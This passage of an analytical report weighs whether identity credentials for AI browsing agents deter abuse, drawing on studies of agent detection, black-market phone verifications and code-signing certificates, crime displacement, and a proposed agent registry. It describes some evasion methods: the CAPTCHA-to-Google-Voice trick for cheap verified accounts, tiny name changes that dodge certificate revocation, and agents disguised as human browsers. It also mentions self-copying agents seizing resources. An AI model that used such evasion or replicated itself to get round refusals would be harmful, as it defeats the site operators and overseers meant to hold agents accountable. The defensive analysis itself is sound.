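Every figure so far for the invented website is based on the assumption that the site can identify which sessions come from agents, but usually it can't. Airport staff can see everyone in the queue, but an agent without a credential can pass for a human visitor, and human visitors far outnumber attackers.

If the invented site also has 4,000,000 human sessions a day, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of those too, reviewers catch about 18 attacks a day without a tier. They catch 21 when 80% of honest agents have credentials. Identification removes most of the honest agents from the unidentified traffic, but the attackers are still hidden among the human sessions.

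The results change if the site can tell most agents from most people. In the lower row of the table, a separate tool correctly flags 95% of agents, wrongly flags 0.5% of people as agents, and sends only suspected agents to the detector.

| Attacks caught per day with 1,000 reviews | No credentials | 80% of honest agents have credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Site can't tell agents from people | 18 | 21 |
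| Site can tell most agents from people | 81 | 290 |

Credentials and agent detection are each much more useful when a site has both, because it can then look for bad actors among the detected agents that lack credentials. With detection alone, the site would have to search through all the agents, which are mostly honest, and with credentials alone it would have to search through all the visitors without them, who are mostly human.

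Several research teams have tested whether such tools could work, with encouraging results. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website and had seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, book flights, shop and post in forums on it, 1,000 times each. Fifty-six students did the same tasks. Browser details such as fonts and screen size were of limited use in telling the agents apart, because several run on the same browser. Behaviour separated them well, since some agents paste whole sentences instead of typing, or jump straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. The team's classifier detected all seven agents, and Cloudflare's detected one.

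Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, looked for signs that a site can read from a single request, without observing the visitor's behaviour. They sent six agents to test sites with different defences, and some got past all of them, including CAPTCHAs. But the team could distinguish every agent from human visitors and from the other agents by combining network data, request headers and browser details. Tools meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot.

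Neither team tested attackers who had studied the detector in order to evade it. Wang and colleagues drew their human sample from one university, and they expect that future agents may behave more like people. An attacker who passes as human is left out of the group of suspects. If the invented site's tool recognised only half of the malicious agents instead of 95%, its reviewers would catch about 177 attacks a day rather than 290.

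Some agents also leave little behaviour to examine. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that an agent reading software documentation may make only one or two requests in a session, because it takes the whole page at once. It doesn't click or scroll, so a site has to rely on the kind of evidence Fayolle and colleagues collected.

### Would honest agents swamp the signal?

A detector can recognise an AI agent without knowing whether it is malicious. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that the signs of an agent came from the software that drives the browser, which generates clicks and keystrokes automatically, and not from the language model's reasoning. A hobbyist and a fraudster who use the same browser tool therefore leave the same signs. Wang and colleagues likewise designed their classifier to detect agents "regardless of intent".

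To find intent, a site has to look at what the agent does. One way is anomaly detection, in which the site learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, such as a shopping agent that tries forty card numbers. This works best when normal activity is uniform. Inside the tier, the site can learn a separate pattern for each operator, so it may notice if a travel company's agent suddenly starts guessing passwords. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tries something similar with agents that don't identify themselves, using their timing, network traces and behaviour to work out which product they are.

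Normal activity outside the tier may vary widely, because it comes from price researchers, home-made assistants, half-finished experiments and small firms' products, each unusual in its own way. The worked example assumed that the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions both inside and outside the tier. But if the agents that join are the predictable ones, they were already causing few false alarms, so removing them saves reviewers little work.

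The condition for sorting to help should therefore use the share of *false alarms* that moves into the tier, which may be much lower than the share of honest sessions. On the invented site with no human visitors, suppose that 80% of honest agents join but had caused only half of the false alarms. The reviewers then catch 153 attacks a day instead of 311. If the agents that joined had caused none of the false alarms, the reviewers would catch 83, the same number as before anyone had a credential.

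Some evidence suggests that many honest agents do look suspicious. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that only seven publish stable names and network addresses that sites can use to recognise them. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Browser Use, also in the index, advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The index shows honest customers using the same disguises as attackers, although it counts products rather than traffic, and more companies have begun signing since then.

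A scheme that signs up only the well-known agents of large companies would identify sessions that a site could already recognise. To reduce its false alarms, the site needs credentials for the agents that now imitate human users. The makers of those agents will want some assurance that their agents won't be blocked once they identify themselves.

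## Which attackers does the cost of a credential deter?

Getting into the identified tier costs an operator something, whether money, paperwork or time, and an attacker who wants to infiltrate it has to pay too. An attacker who works for money will buy a credential only if it earns back its price before someone revokes it. A credential therefore pays if

*n* × *g* > *c*,

where *n* is the number of attempts the attacker makes before losing the credential, *g* is the expected gain from each attempt after its other costs, and *c* is the price of the credential.

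Suppose a spammer gains $0.001 from each fake review an agent posts, pays $0.50 for a credential and posts 200 reviews before losing it. The spammer earns $0.20, for a loss of $0.30, and would have needed 500 reviews to break even. A price of $0.50, or even $50, would hardly deter an intruder who expects $10,000 from breaking into one company.

Here *g* counts only what the credential adds, so no price deters anyone at a site that treats unsigned requests just as well.

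### Why small costs matter to mass attackers

Many people neglect basic security, yet most of them come to no harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by the attacker's costs. An attacker can search one person's defences for the weakest point, but attacking a million people this way means paying for a million searches, most of which find nothing.

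Their example is a bank account that someone could open by knowing the name of the owner's dog. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a dog's name costs $2 and that one name in 10,000 opens an account with $5,000 in it. A million names would open 100 accounts and bring in $500,000, but finding the names would cost $2 million. The attack would lose $1.5 million even though the accounts are badly protected.

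Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that attackers who prey on ordinary internet users for money must make a profit on average, and that they have limited gains and real costs. Even a cheap credential can therefore stop a very large attack if the attacker's profit margin is thin. The argument doesn't apply to attackers who aren't after money, such as government spies or people with a grudge.

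*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for each victim. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need victims who are worth much more than average and a way to identify them. This distinction roughly matches the one between sophisticated attackers and commodity abusers, who mostly run scalable attacks. A credential that lasts for only a limited number of attempts makes those attacks less scalable, because reaching more victims means buying more credentials.

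### Fast revocation can replace a high price

The number of attempts depends on how fast the attacker works and how long the credential lasts. The table shows what happens to a spammer who makes 100 attempts an hour and gains $0.001 from each.

| Time until revocation | Attempts | Result with a $0.50 credential | Price at which the spammer breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 200 | Loses $0.30 | $0.20 |
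| 1 day | 2,400 | Gains $1.90 | $2.40 |
| 1 week | 16,800 | Gains $16.30 | $16.80 |
| 30 days | 72,000 | Gains $71.50 | $72.00 |

A scheme that revokes bad credentials within two hours can deter this spammer by charging anything above 20 cents, while one that takes a month has to charge more than $72. Honest operators have to pay the same price, so fast revocation is much cheaper for them, provided the scheme rarely revokes their credentials by mistake. Fast revocation also limits attackers who don't care about profit, since a vandal with the same agent gets 200 attempts instead of 72,000.

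But the spammer can work faster. At 1,000 attempts an hour, the spammer earns $2 from the credential in two hours, which makes it worth buying again. So the scheme also needs to limit how quickly an agent can use a new credential.

Revoking a credential does less to stop an intruder, who may need only one successful attempt. It helps if the break-in requires several days of signed requests and someone notices on the first day. Responding that quickly is hard. Anthropic, for example, took ten days to ban the accounts behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

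### When a new identity is free

Revocation deters the spammer only if a replacement credential costs something. If it is free, *c* is zero and any gain makes getting one worthwhile. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses a simple game to show how free identities affect a community.

In each round, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. After every round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

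If names are permanent, one rule is enough to keep everyone cooperating. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the last round, and they cheat anyone who broke it. A player who breaks the rule gets 2 points instead of 1, but to return to good standing must then cooperate with a partner who cheats, and gets −1 instead of 1. Because the later loss is twice the gain, breaking the rule brings no expected benefit if players have at least an even chance of staying for another round.

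If players can change names for free, a cheat can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. The other players can protect themselves by treating every newcomer badly for a while, even the honest ones. Friedman and Resnick call this making newcomers "pay their dues". They prove that in a large community with a few malicious players, or with occasional honest mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this one.

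*Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) applies the same reasoning to today's online communities, where people can easily evade a ban and leave moderators and other users to deal with the consequences.

A website can make a credential's price a stronger deterrent by limiting how often new credentials can be used. If it allows only 10 attempts an hour on the first day and revokes bad credentials within that day, the spammer gets at most 240 attempts and earns at most $0.24. A price of $0.50 is then enough to make the spammer lose money, whereas without the limit the spammer would have made a profit in the same time.

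Friedman and Resnick consider two other solutions. The first is an entry fee, which lets a community trust newcomers from the start but shuts out honest people who would gain less than the fee from joining. In the second, an issuer gives each person a single identifier for each community. The identifier isn't linked to their real name and can't be replaced, so a ban would last and the person could remain anonymous. For agents, the identifier would have to belong to the person or company behind them, because an operator can create new agents at will. The issuer would also have to stop people from selling their identifiers or registering under false names.

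### What a fake phone-verified account costs

No public price list covers stolen or fraudulent agent credentials, but well-established markets exist for other false identities. Many platforms ask new users to enter a code texted to a phone number, on the assumption that phone numbers are hard to collect. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these verifications in bulk.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of this market. The index tracks daily prices in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms, according to the paper behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The researchers identified 17 vendors, focused on the ten with the most traffic, and calculated prices from four of them at a time. In the year to July 2025, the average verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26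 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID.

The listed price of a verification can understate its real cost, because some verifications fail. Unless the vendor gives refunds, if one verification in five works, each success costs five times the listed price on average. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Platforms block many cheap virtual numbers, but a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

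High prices in one country don't help much if attackers can register in another. The Cambridge team compared the prices of fake accounts in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where users can see each other's phone numbers and a foreign number looks suspicious. The team found no such increase on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in Russia can comment on an American election without most readers noticing. Similarly, if websites treat every issuer's agent credentials alike, attackers will use the cheapest issuer, however strict the others are.

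The researchers think higher SIM prices probably suppress abuse, but their index measures prices and stock, so it can't confirm that.

### How sellers get around the intended cost

*Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, an older study of Google accounts, shows how sellers respond when an issuer makes registration harder. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues tracked 14 merchants' prices and bought 2,217 phone-verified accounts from seven of them. All the accounts worked on delivery, and prices ranged from $85 to $500 per thousand. Google had disabled 68% within a month, so a buyer who needed accounts to last that long paid, on average, about three times the listed price for each one that did.

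Phone verification had made accounts 10 to 100 times more expensive than unverified ones, but merchants found a way to avoid most of the intended cost. They solved one CAPTCHA at a free text-message service to get a phone number, used it to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, and registered five accounts with each of those, for a total of 25 accounts per CAPTCHA. Paid human solvers charged $0.70 per thousand CAPTCHAs, so verifying a thousand Google accounts by phone cost about three cents.

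*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy, 2014), the published paper from the same study, links a 30 to 40% fall in account prices to such free internet numbers and to short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. In January, Google blocked the numbers that people could get by solving a CAPTCHA and allowed only one account per number from several other suspicious sources, and prices then returned to their earlier level.

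Thomas and colleagues bought another 2,478 accounts in April. Bandwidth.com, a carrier for internet phone numbers, had supplied 80% of the numbers in the first batch but only 12% in the second. Merchants had partly moved to internet phone services that the researchers hadn't seen before, and were registering as many accounts on each number as Google allowed. So the crackdown raised the price again but didn't end the trade. Thomas and colleagues recommend watching black-market prices for early warning that a defence is failing, which an issuer of agent credentials could also do.

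### Expensive certificates still sell

Code-signing certificates resemble agent credentials more closely than phone numbers do. A software company signs its programs with one, and Windows checks the signature to identify the publisher. A certificate authority is supposed to verify the company's identity before issuing the certificate.

For *Issued for Abuse* (2018), Kozák, Kwon and colleagues searched 28 forums and dozens of other sites and found four leading black-market certificate vendors. Ordinary certificates mostly cost $350 to $500. Extended-validation certificates, which require stricter identity checks and come with a hardware token, cost $1,600 to $3,000. The team checked one vendor's online stock every five minutes for 104 days in 2017. In that time the shop sold 41 certificates for a total of $16,150, and it often sold out within a day of restocking.

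The vendors claimed that their certificates were newly issued by certificate authorities, not stolen. Evidence from 14,221 signed malware samples supports this claim. Where the signing date was reliable, attackers had used around 60% of the certificates to sign malware within a month of issue, which would be unlikely if they first had to steal them from honest companies. Five certificates in the sample also matched the shop's description and restocking dates. They belonged to young British companies, some only about a month old when they received their certificates.

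The table compares these prices with what the spammer and the intruder could earn.

| False identity | Price | Spam attempts needed to earn it back | Share of the intruder's $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK phone verification, 2024–25 | $0.10 | 100 | 0.001% |
| US phone verification, 2024–25 | $0.26 | 260 | 0.003% |
| Japanese phone verification, 2024–25 | $4.93 | 4,930 | 0.05% |
| Ordinary code-signing certificate, 2017 | $350–500 | 350,000–500,000 | 3.5–5% |
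| Extended-validation certificate, 2017 | $1,600–3,000 | 1.6–3 million | 16–30% |

A spammer who gets 200 attempts can afford a British phone number but not an American one. The intruder would still have at least $7,000 left after buying even the most expensive certificate.

The certificate market also shows what dues can cost an attacker. SmartScreen, the reputation system in Windows, warns users about programs from unknown publishers even if the signature is valid. According to the shop's advice, a new certificate needed about 2,000 to 3,000 installations of harmless software before the warnings stopped. These dues doubled one vendor's price, from $400 for a certificate without a reputation to $800 for one with it.

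### Slow revocation keeps the trade profitable

Malware authors pay these prices because certificates last. The vendors told customers that revocation usually "takes ages", and some offered a free or cheap replacement if security software blocked a certificate too soon.

*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the situation had not improved much. Issuers had revoked only 17.56% of the 11,797 certificates from public authorities that the study found on malware. The study found no significant relationship between what the ten largest authorities charged for a one-year certificate and how many of their certificates attackers abused. Ten authorities are too few to rule out an effect, but the result is what one would expect if attackers can use certificates long enough to recoup any ordinary price.

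Attackers also plan for revocation. Among certificates that attackers had obtained with stolen or invented identities, 84% were valid for only a year, compared with 29% of those on harmless software. One-year certificates cost less, so an attacker loses less if the authority revokes one early. In one case, the authority Sectigo revoked an attacker's first two certificates but then issued the same attacker 16 more, of which it eventually revoked seven. Revocation is much weaker if the issuer doesn't recognise a returning applicant, and Zhao and colleagues found many attackers making tiny changes to a company's name, such as replacing a capital I with a lower-case l, so that the authority wouldn't connect a new application with an old one.

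Agent credentials should be easier to revoke than code-signing certificates. A program that was signed and time-stamped years ago can still pass Windows' checks after the certificate expires. An agent has to sign each new request, so a site can refuse the next request as soon as it learns that the key is bad. But the site still has to notice the abuse, and the issuer has to recognise a returning customer.

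Issuers may sometimes be able to act before an attack. *P wave of malicious code signing* reports that certificate sellers test whether a certificate looks trustworthy before selling it, by signing harmless software and uploading it to malware-scanning services. By collecting those uploads, the researchers predicted which certificates attackers would later abuse. Sellers of agent credentials may well test them on websites in the same way. Revoking a credential at that stage would help even against an intruder who needs only one attempt.

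Skilled attackers can also avoid the purchase price by stealing a credential. The Hacker News' *GoldenEyeDog Subgroup Linked to DigiCert Breach and Code-Signing Certificate Theft* (2026) reports that a criminal group broke into a support worker's device at the certificate authority DigiCert in April 2026 and took certificates meant for customers. A stolen credential may also last longer. In Zhao and colleagues' data, antivirus services first detected malware signed with a stolen key an average of 66 days after signing, compared with 25 days when attackers had obtained the certificate under a real company's name and 39 days when they had used an invented one.

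### Attackers between the spammer and the intruder

Spammers and intruders are the extremes, and AI may increase the number of attackers in between. In the dogs' names example, the attack failed because finding each name cost $2 in labor. If an agent can find a name for 10 cents, each attempt has an expected profit of 40 cents, and an attack that targets a million people individually earns $400,000.

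Whether a credential stops this attack depends on how many lookups it allows. A $0.50 credential makes the attack unprofitable again if the site revokes it after one lookup, but adds only a quarter of a cent per lookup if it lasts for 200.

Harder attacks are also getting cheaper. On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, a full-length attempt with a Claude model cost about $85, while a human expert would need about 20 hours. If the expert charged $100 an hour and one attempt in ten succeeded, a target would have to be worth more than $20,000 for the attacker to profit. With the model and the same success rate, it would have to be worth more than $850. Far more organisations meet that lower threshold, although real attempts would probably fail more often than simulated ones.

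It is less clear that people without skill can now carry out such attacks. The lone operator who directed an agent through the Mexican break-ins and the Chinese undergraduates who organised an exploit workshop show that small or inexperienced groups can do a great deal with AI. But they probably already knew something about computer security, so their cases are weaker evidence about complete novices.

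For the attackers in between, the expected profit on each attempt matters more than skill. Suppose an attacker spends $85 for a one-in-ten chance at $1,000. The expected profit is $15, so a $20 credential that lasts for one attempt would stop the attack. The same attacker with a $10,000 target expects a profit of $915 and would pay the $20. As AI reduces attackers' other costs, expected profits grow, so a credential has to cost more or last for fewer attempts to deter the same attacks.

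### Many small attacks or a few large ones

If credentials mostly deter attackers with thin margins, the value of credentials depends on how much harm those attackers do. The attackers' gains are a poor measure of that harm. Suppose spammers post 10 million messages a month on an online marketplace and earn $0.001 per message. They make $10,000 a month, the same as the intruder expects from one break-in. But if every message wastes two seconds of someone's time and time is worth $20 an hour, the spam costs its readers about $111,000 a month.

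Suppose the marketplace also suffers a break-in every two months that costs it and its customers $1 million, or an average of $500,000 a month. A credential that stopped all the spam but none of the break-ins would reduce the total harm by about 18%. If each break-in cost $100,000 instead, the reduction would be about 69%. Deterring commodity abusers may therefore help a second-hand furniture marketplace a lot but a hospital with millions of patient records very little.

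Deterring commodity abusers can also help defenders catch sophisticated attackers. Suppose the invented website, whose reviewers can check 1,000 flags a day, has 80% of its honest agents in the tier. Of its 1,000 malicious sessions, 900 come from commodity abusers and 100 from sophisticated attackers. The reviewers catch about 31 of those 100. If the price of a credential and strict limits on unsigned agents drive away all the commodity abusers, the reviewers have fewer flags to choose from and catch about 43. A site that can already tell which flags come from sophisticated attackers would check those first and gain less from the shorter queue.

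## Do blocked attackers give up or move elsewhere?

A spammer who can't earn back the price of a credential may quit, or may send the same messages on a marketplace that doesn't require one. Criminologists call the second outcome displacement and classify it by what the offender changes.

| What changes | On the street | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A burglar skips houses with alarms and robs one without | A fraudster's agent leaves a shop that checks credentials for one that doesn't |
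| Method | A thief who can't force a lock steals the key | An attacker makes the agent look like a human visitor |
| Time | A thief waits until the guard goes home | An attacker waits for a busy sale, when the shop relaxes its rules |
| Place | A drug dealer moves to the next street | An attacker leaves one country's websites for another's |
| Offender | A new dealer takes over an arrested dealer's corner | A new spammer serves the customers of one who quit |

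Abuse can also fall in places that a measure doesn't protect, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Offenders may not know how far the protection reaches, so a burglar who hears that some houses on a street have hidden alarms may avoid the whole street. Offenders who lose their best targets may also quit because they no longer earn enough from the rest.

### How much movement cancels the gain

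Suppose a measure prevents *A* attacks on the sites that use it. A fraction *d* of those attacks move elsewhere, and each one that moves does *r* times the harm of an average prevented attack. The net reduction in harm, counted in average attacks, is

*A* × (1 − *d* × *r*).

If a credential rule blocks 1,000 attacks and 60% of them move elsewhere, each doing 0.8 times the original harm, the rule reduces harm by the equivalent of 520 attacks. If only 10% move, but to a method twelve times as harmful, they do as much harm as 1,200 of the original attacks. The rule then increases harm by the equivalent of 200 attacks, although attackers gave up on the other 900.

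A measure breaks even when *r* equals 1/*d*, so if half of the attacks move, each would have to do twice the original harm to cancel the gain. If the rule also prevents 100 attacks on unprotected sites, this diffusion raises the net reduction in the first case from 520 to 620.

The attackers who move are unlikely to be typical, because those with the most to gain have the strongest reason to keep trying. Suppose the 1,000 prevented attacks are 900 spam messages that do $1 of harm each and 100 frauds that do $100 each, for a total of $10,900. If the spammers quit and the fraudsters all move, the number of attacks falls by 90%, but the harm falls by only $900, or about 8%.

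### What criminologists have measured

Credential checks resemble what criminologists call situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, street lighting and cameras to make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding in a particular setting. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, covering 574 observations. Crime moved elsewhere or changed form (displacement) in 26% of the observations, and the benefits spread beyond the measure's intended targets (diffusion of benefits) in 27%. When displacement occurred, it was smaller on average than the gain from the measure.

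The 26% is the share of observations in which some displacement appeared, not the share of crime that moved, so it isn't an estimate of *d*. The 574 observations are also not independent tests, because each evaluation supplied between five and six of them on average. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, the two researchers started with more than 200 evaluations, but only the 102 offered some way to look for displacement or diffusion. Two reviewers then recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" either one, which is a weaker standard than showing that offenders moved. The Center recommends using the numbers as a general guide.

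*Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2006) reports a study designed to detect displacement, which most evaluations examine only as an afterthought. Police in Jersey City, New Jersey, concentrated on two places with a lot of street crime, mainly drug dealing and prostitution, and left the surrounding streets alone. Researchers made more than 6,000 observations of 20 minutes each in the target areas and the nearby streets, and interviewed people there. Crime did not simply move to the nearby streets, which were more likely to improve than to get worse.

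Newer reviews agree. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, examined policing aimed at small areas. In most of the cases they could compare, crime also fell in the surrounding areas, though they couldn't test that result statistically. They conclude that displacement is "far from inevitable" and that diffusion, where nearby areas also benefit, is more likely. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers 43 studies of larger areas, 20 of them in a meta-analysis, and also finds displacement uncommon.

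These results are evidence against the assumption that blocked attackers always move elsewhere. But street offenders have reasons to stay that an AI agent's operator doesn't have. A drug dealer needs customers who know where to find him, and a rival may control the next street. An operator can send an agent to a different shop by changing one line of its instructions.

### Why distant displacement is easy to miss

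To measure displacement, researchers compare three areas: the one the police target, a nearby one where offenders might go, and a control area too far away for the operation to affect. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area, stay at 100 in the nearby area, and fall from 1,000 to 900 in the control area. The 10% fall in the control area suggests that burglaries would have fallen to 90 in each of the other two areas without the operation. The operation therefore prevented 30 burglaries in the target area, but the nearby area had 10 more than expected, so about a third of the prevented burglaries moved there.

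The weighted displacement quotient, a common measure in this research, is based on the same comparison and is −0.33 here. Negative values indicate displacement, positive values indicate diffusion, and values below −1 mean that displacement has more than cancelled the gain. If every burglary does equal harm, the quotient without its minus sign estimates *d* × *r*.

Researchers using this method find displacement only in the places they check. If another 15 of the 30 prevented burglaries moved to 15 distant districts with about 100 burglaries a year each, every district would gain one. Burglary in a district that size can easily vary by 10 from year to year, so nobody would notice the increase, even though 25 of the 30 burglaries had moved. Researchers can also easily miss a switch to another type of crime, because a burglar who takes up card fraud disappears from the burglary figures.

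Both problems are worse online. A website has no neighbouring streets for researchers to watch, and fraudsters blocked at one shop may spread out over thousands of others. The best solution is to measure total abuse instead of following it from place to place. Researchers can do this for a few kinds of online attack.

### Card fraud after the chip

Chip payment cards are the standard example of displacement by method. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a fraudster who copied it could make a working duplicate. A chip computes a new code for each purchase, and copied data can't produce the next one. But online customers type in the card number and don't use the chip. As shops adopted chips, fraud with duplicate cards became harder, and fraudsters turned to websites and to foreign shops that still read the stripe.

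Fraud figures alone can exaggerate how much fraud moved online, because online shopping was growing in the same years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that duplicate-card fraud falls from $100 million to $40 million a year while online card fraud rises from $50 million to $110 million. The total stays at $150 million, so all $60 million appears to have moved online. But if online sales doubled in that time, online fraud might have reached $100 million without the chip. Only $10 million would then have moved, and the chip would have reduced total fraud by $50 million.

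Banks made one route much safer but left another open, and fraudsters already had what they needed to use it. A shop that demands credentials from agents but accepts anyone who appears to be human leaves a similar route open. Banks, though, could see both kinds of fraud in their own accounts, while a shop can't see the fraud that moves to a competitor because of its rules.

### Police action against attack-for-hire services

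Booters are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers pay a few tens of dollars a month and need no technical skill. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) analysed leaked records from one booter, VDoS. It earned more than $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks, which works out to about 65 cents per attack. The attacks caused a total of 48 years of disruption, or roughly 28 minutes each.

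Customers can easily switch booters, so police action against one booter might achieve nothing. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, tested this with a five-year record of attacks. They ran decoy servers, typically about 65 at a time, that looked like the machines booters exploit to amplify their traffic, and recorded each attack that used a decoy. The data covered the whole market, so the total still included attacks by customers who had switched booters.

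Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, as would be expected if attackers moved to other booters. Broader action reduced them for longer. When Hack Forums, a site where many booters advertised, closed its booter section, attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI combined arrests with the closure of many booters at once, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. If attacks then returned to their old level, the operation prevented about three weeks' worth of attacks, or 6% of a year's total.

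Collier and colleagues also credit police advertising aimed at potential customers. They think the market is vulnerable because it depends on people to keep the servers running, a job that requires some skill but is tedious and has low status. Customers can move to another booter in minutes, but a booter that loses its server manager may struggle to find a replacement.

A later campaign had weaker results. Police in several countries seized about 60 booter domains in December 2022 and May 2023, according to FastNetMon's *Cambridge study examines global law enforcement efforts against DDoS-for-hire services* (2025). *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) combined attack records with web traffic, visits to the seized sites and conversations on underground forums. More than half of the booters from the first wave returned under new domains, typically within a day, but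 the new sites attracted 80 to 90% fewer visitors. The first wave cut attacks by 20 to 40%, the second had little effect, and the overall drop in attacks lasted about six weeks at most.

These studies show that even customers with cheap alternatives don't all move at once. Some lose their usual supplier, and others become nervous or lose interest. Unlike a raid, a credential rule stays in force, so attackers can't wait for it to end. But they have time to study it, and the booters' quick return suggests that people who make money from abuse will do so.

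### Where blocked agents would go

When a website refuses agents without credentials, an attacker can disguise the agent as a person or find a site that doesn't check. The choice depends on the target. Someone testing stolen card numbers can use almost any shop that accepts small payments, so changing shops is easiest, but someone who wants one hospital's records can't get them elsewhere and has to change methods.

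An agent disguised as a human may do less harm if the site limits people more strictly than it limited agents. Suppose a shop used to let unidentified agents try 200 passwords an hour but allows a human visitor only 20. If 90% of the blocked attackers switch to disguised agents and each makes a tenth as many attempts, *d* × *r* is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the rule removes 91% of the harm. If the shop has no limit for human visitors, *r* stays near 1 and the rule removes only about 10%.

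An attack that moves to a site with no checks may do more harm than it would have done at the first site. The first sites to demand credentials will probably be large ones with fraud teams, and the attackers they block will move to smaller shops that take weeks to notice fraud. If 70% of blocked attacks move and each does 1.5 times the damage, *d* × *r* is 1.05 and total harm rises slightly.

If model providers tighten their checks, for example, an attacker might switch to an open-weight model. The attacker would then have a weaker tool but would escape the provider's monitoring, so *r* could be above or below 1.

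Blocking an agent can also protect other sites, an effect called diffusion of benefits. If a provider closes an account after one shop complains, the other sites the agent would have visited are protected too. But this helps mainly against agents that present a credential. Burglars who don't know which houses are protected may avoid the whole street, but that uncertainty is harder to maintain online because an attacker can test whether a site demands credentials with one request.

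We don't have measurements of *d* or *r* for agents. The street studies give us reason to doubt that all blocked abuse moves elsewhere, but the online cases give us reason to expect more movement than on the street.

### Does each refusal leave attackers less room?

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that unregistered agents will have fewer places to go as more organisations refuse them. They propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which an independent registry links every agent to a legally responsible person. Organisations that adopt AULA's admission rule deal only with registered agents, and each can adopt it without waiting for others.

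Blycha and colleagues apply the argument mainly to agents that copy themselves. Such an agent needs computing power, money and data, and it has fewer ways to trade for them as more organisations refuse to deal with it. They accept that AULA wouldn't stop the agent from breaking into a device and taking what it needs. They also concede that people with "means and motive" can operate outside the framework, at a higher cost.

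Reducing the number of open targets may not reduce harm, because attackers can move to the targets that remain. Suppose unregistered agents commit 1,000 frauds a month against 100 similar shops, or ten per shop. If 50 shops refuse such agents and the fraudsters all move, the other 50 suffer 20 frauds each. If 90 refuse, the last ten suffer 100 each, and the total is still 1,000. The total falls only when the open shops have too little left to steal or start refusing these agents too.

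The extra fraud might persuade them to refuse. Say each fraud costs a shop $100, and refusing unregistered agents costs it $1,500 a month in profit from honest customers whose agents aren't registered. Ten frauds a month cost a shop only $1,000, so no shop gains by refusing first. But if 34 shops refuse anyway, each of the other 66 loses about $1,515 a month to fraud and would save money by refusing too. Each shop that refuses pushes more fraud onto the rest, so refusal would spread to all 100.

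But honest customers can move too. If the customers turned away by the 34 shops go to the other 66, each open shop earns about $2,273 a month from unregistered agents, which is more than it loses to fraud. These earnings and losses grow at the same rate as more shops refuse unregistered agents, so staying open always pays better and adoption stops at 34 shops.

The result changes if honest operators have already registered agents that bring in 40% of the honest business. Refusing unregistered agents then costs a shop $900 instead of $1,500, and every shop gains by refusing them from the start. In this example, adoption depends more on how many honest agents register than on pressure from displaced fraud. Blycha and colleagues warn that the registered share falls whenever people deploy new agents without registering them, so they want registration to be a condition of deployment from the outset.

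Blycha and colleagues compare AULA to the registration of companies, cars and ships, but the law makes owners register all three, so these precedents also support a legal requirement better than voluntary adoption. The closest evidence for voluntary refusal comes from banks, some of which have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts. Blycha and colleagues quote a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who attributes this to the lack of agreed standards for verifying an agent and what its customer authorised. Organisations with a lot to lose may therefore refuse agents even when no law requires it. But a bank that blocks outside agents whether or not they can identify themselves gives their operators no reason to register.

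Blycha and colleagues are running simulations to measure how much AULA reduces harm and how that depends on the share of participants who register, but they have not yet published the results. The simulations would also need to account for agents that pass as people. Australia's Gradient Institute points out, in a report that Blycha and colleagues use to test their design, that an undeclared agent can use the interface meant for humans. To prevent this, Blycha and colleagues would rely on separate channels for agents and on checks that a visitor is a live person. If all 100 shops refused unregistered agents but half of the frauds came from agents that passed those checks, 500 frauds a month would remain, and there would be no more shops to sign up.

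## What happened when email, phone calls and web crawlers got identity rules?

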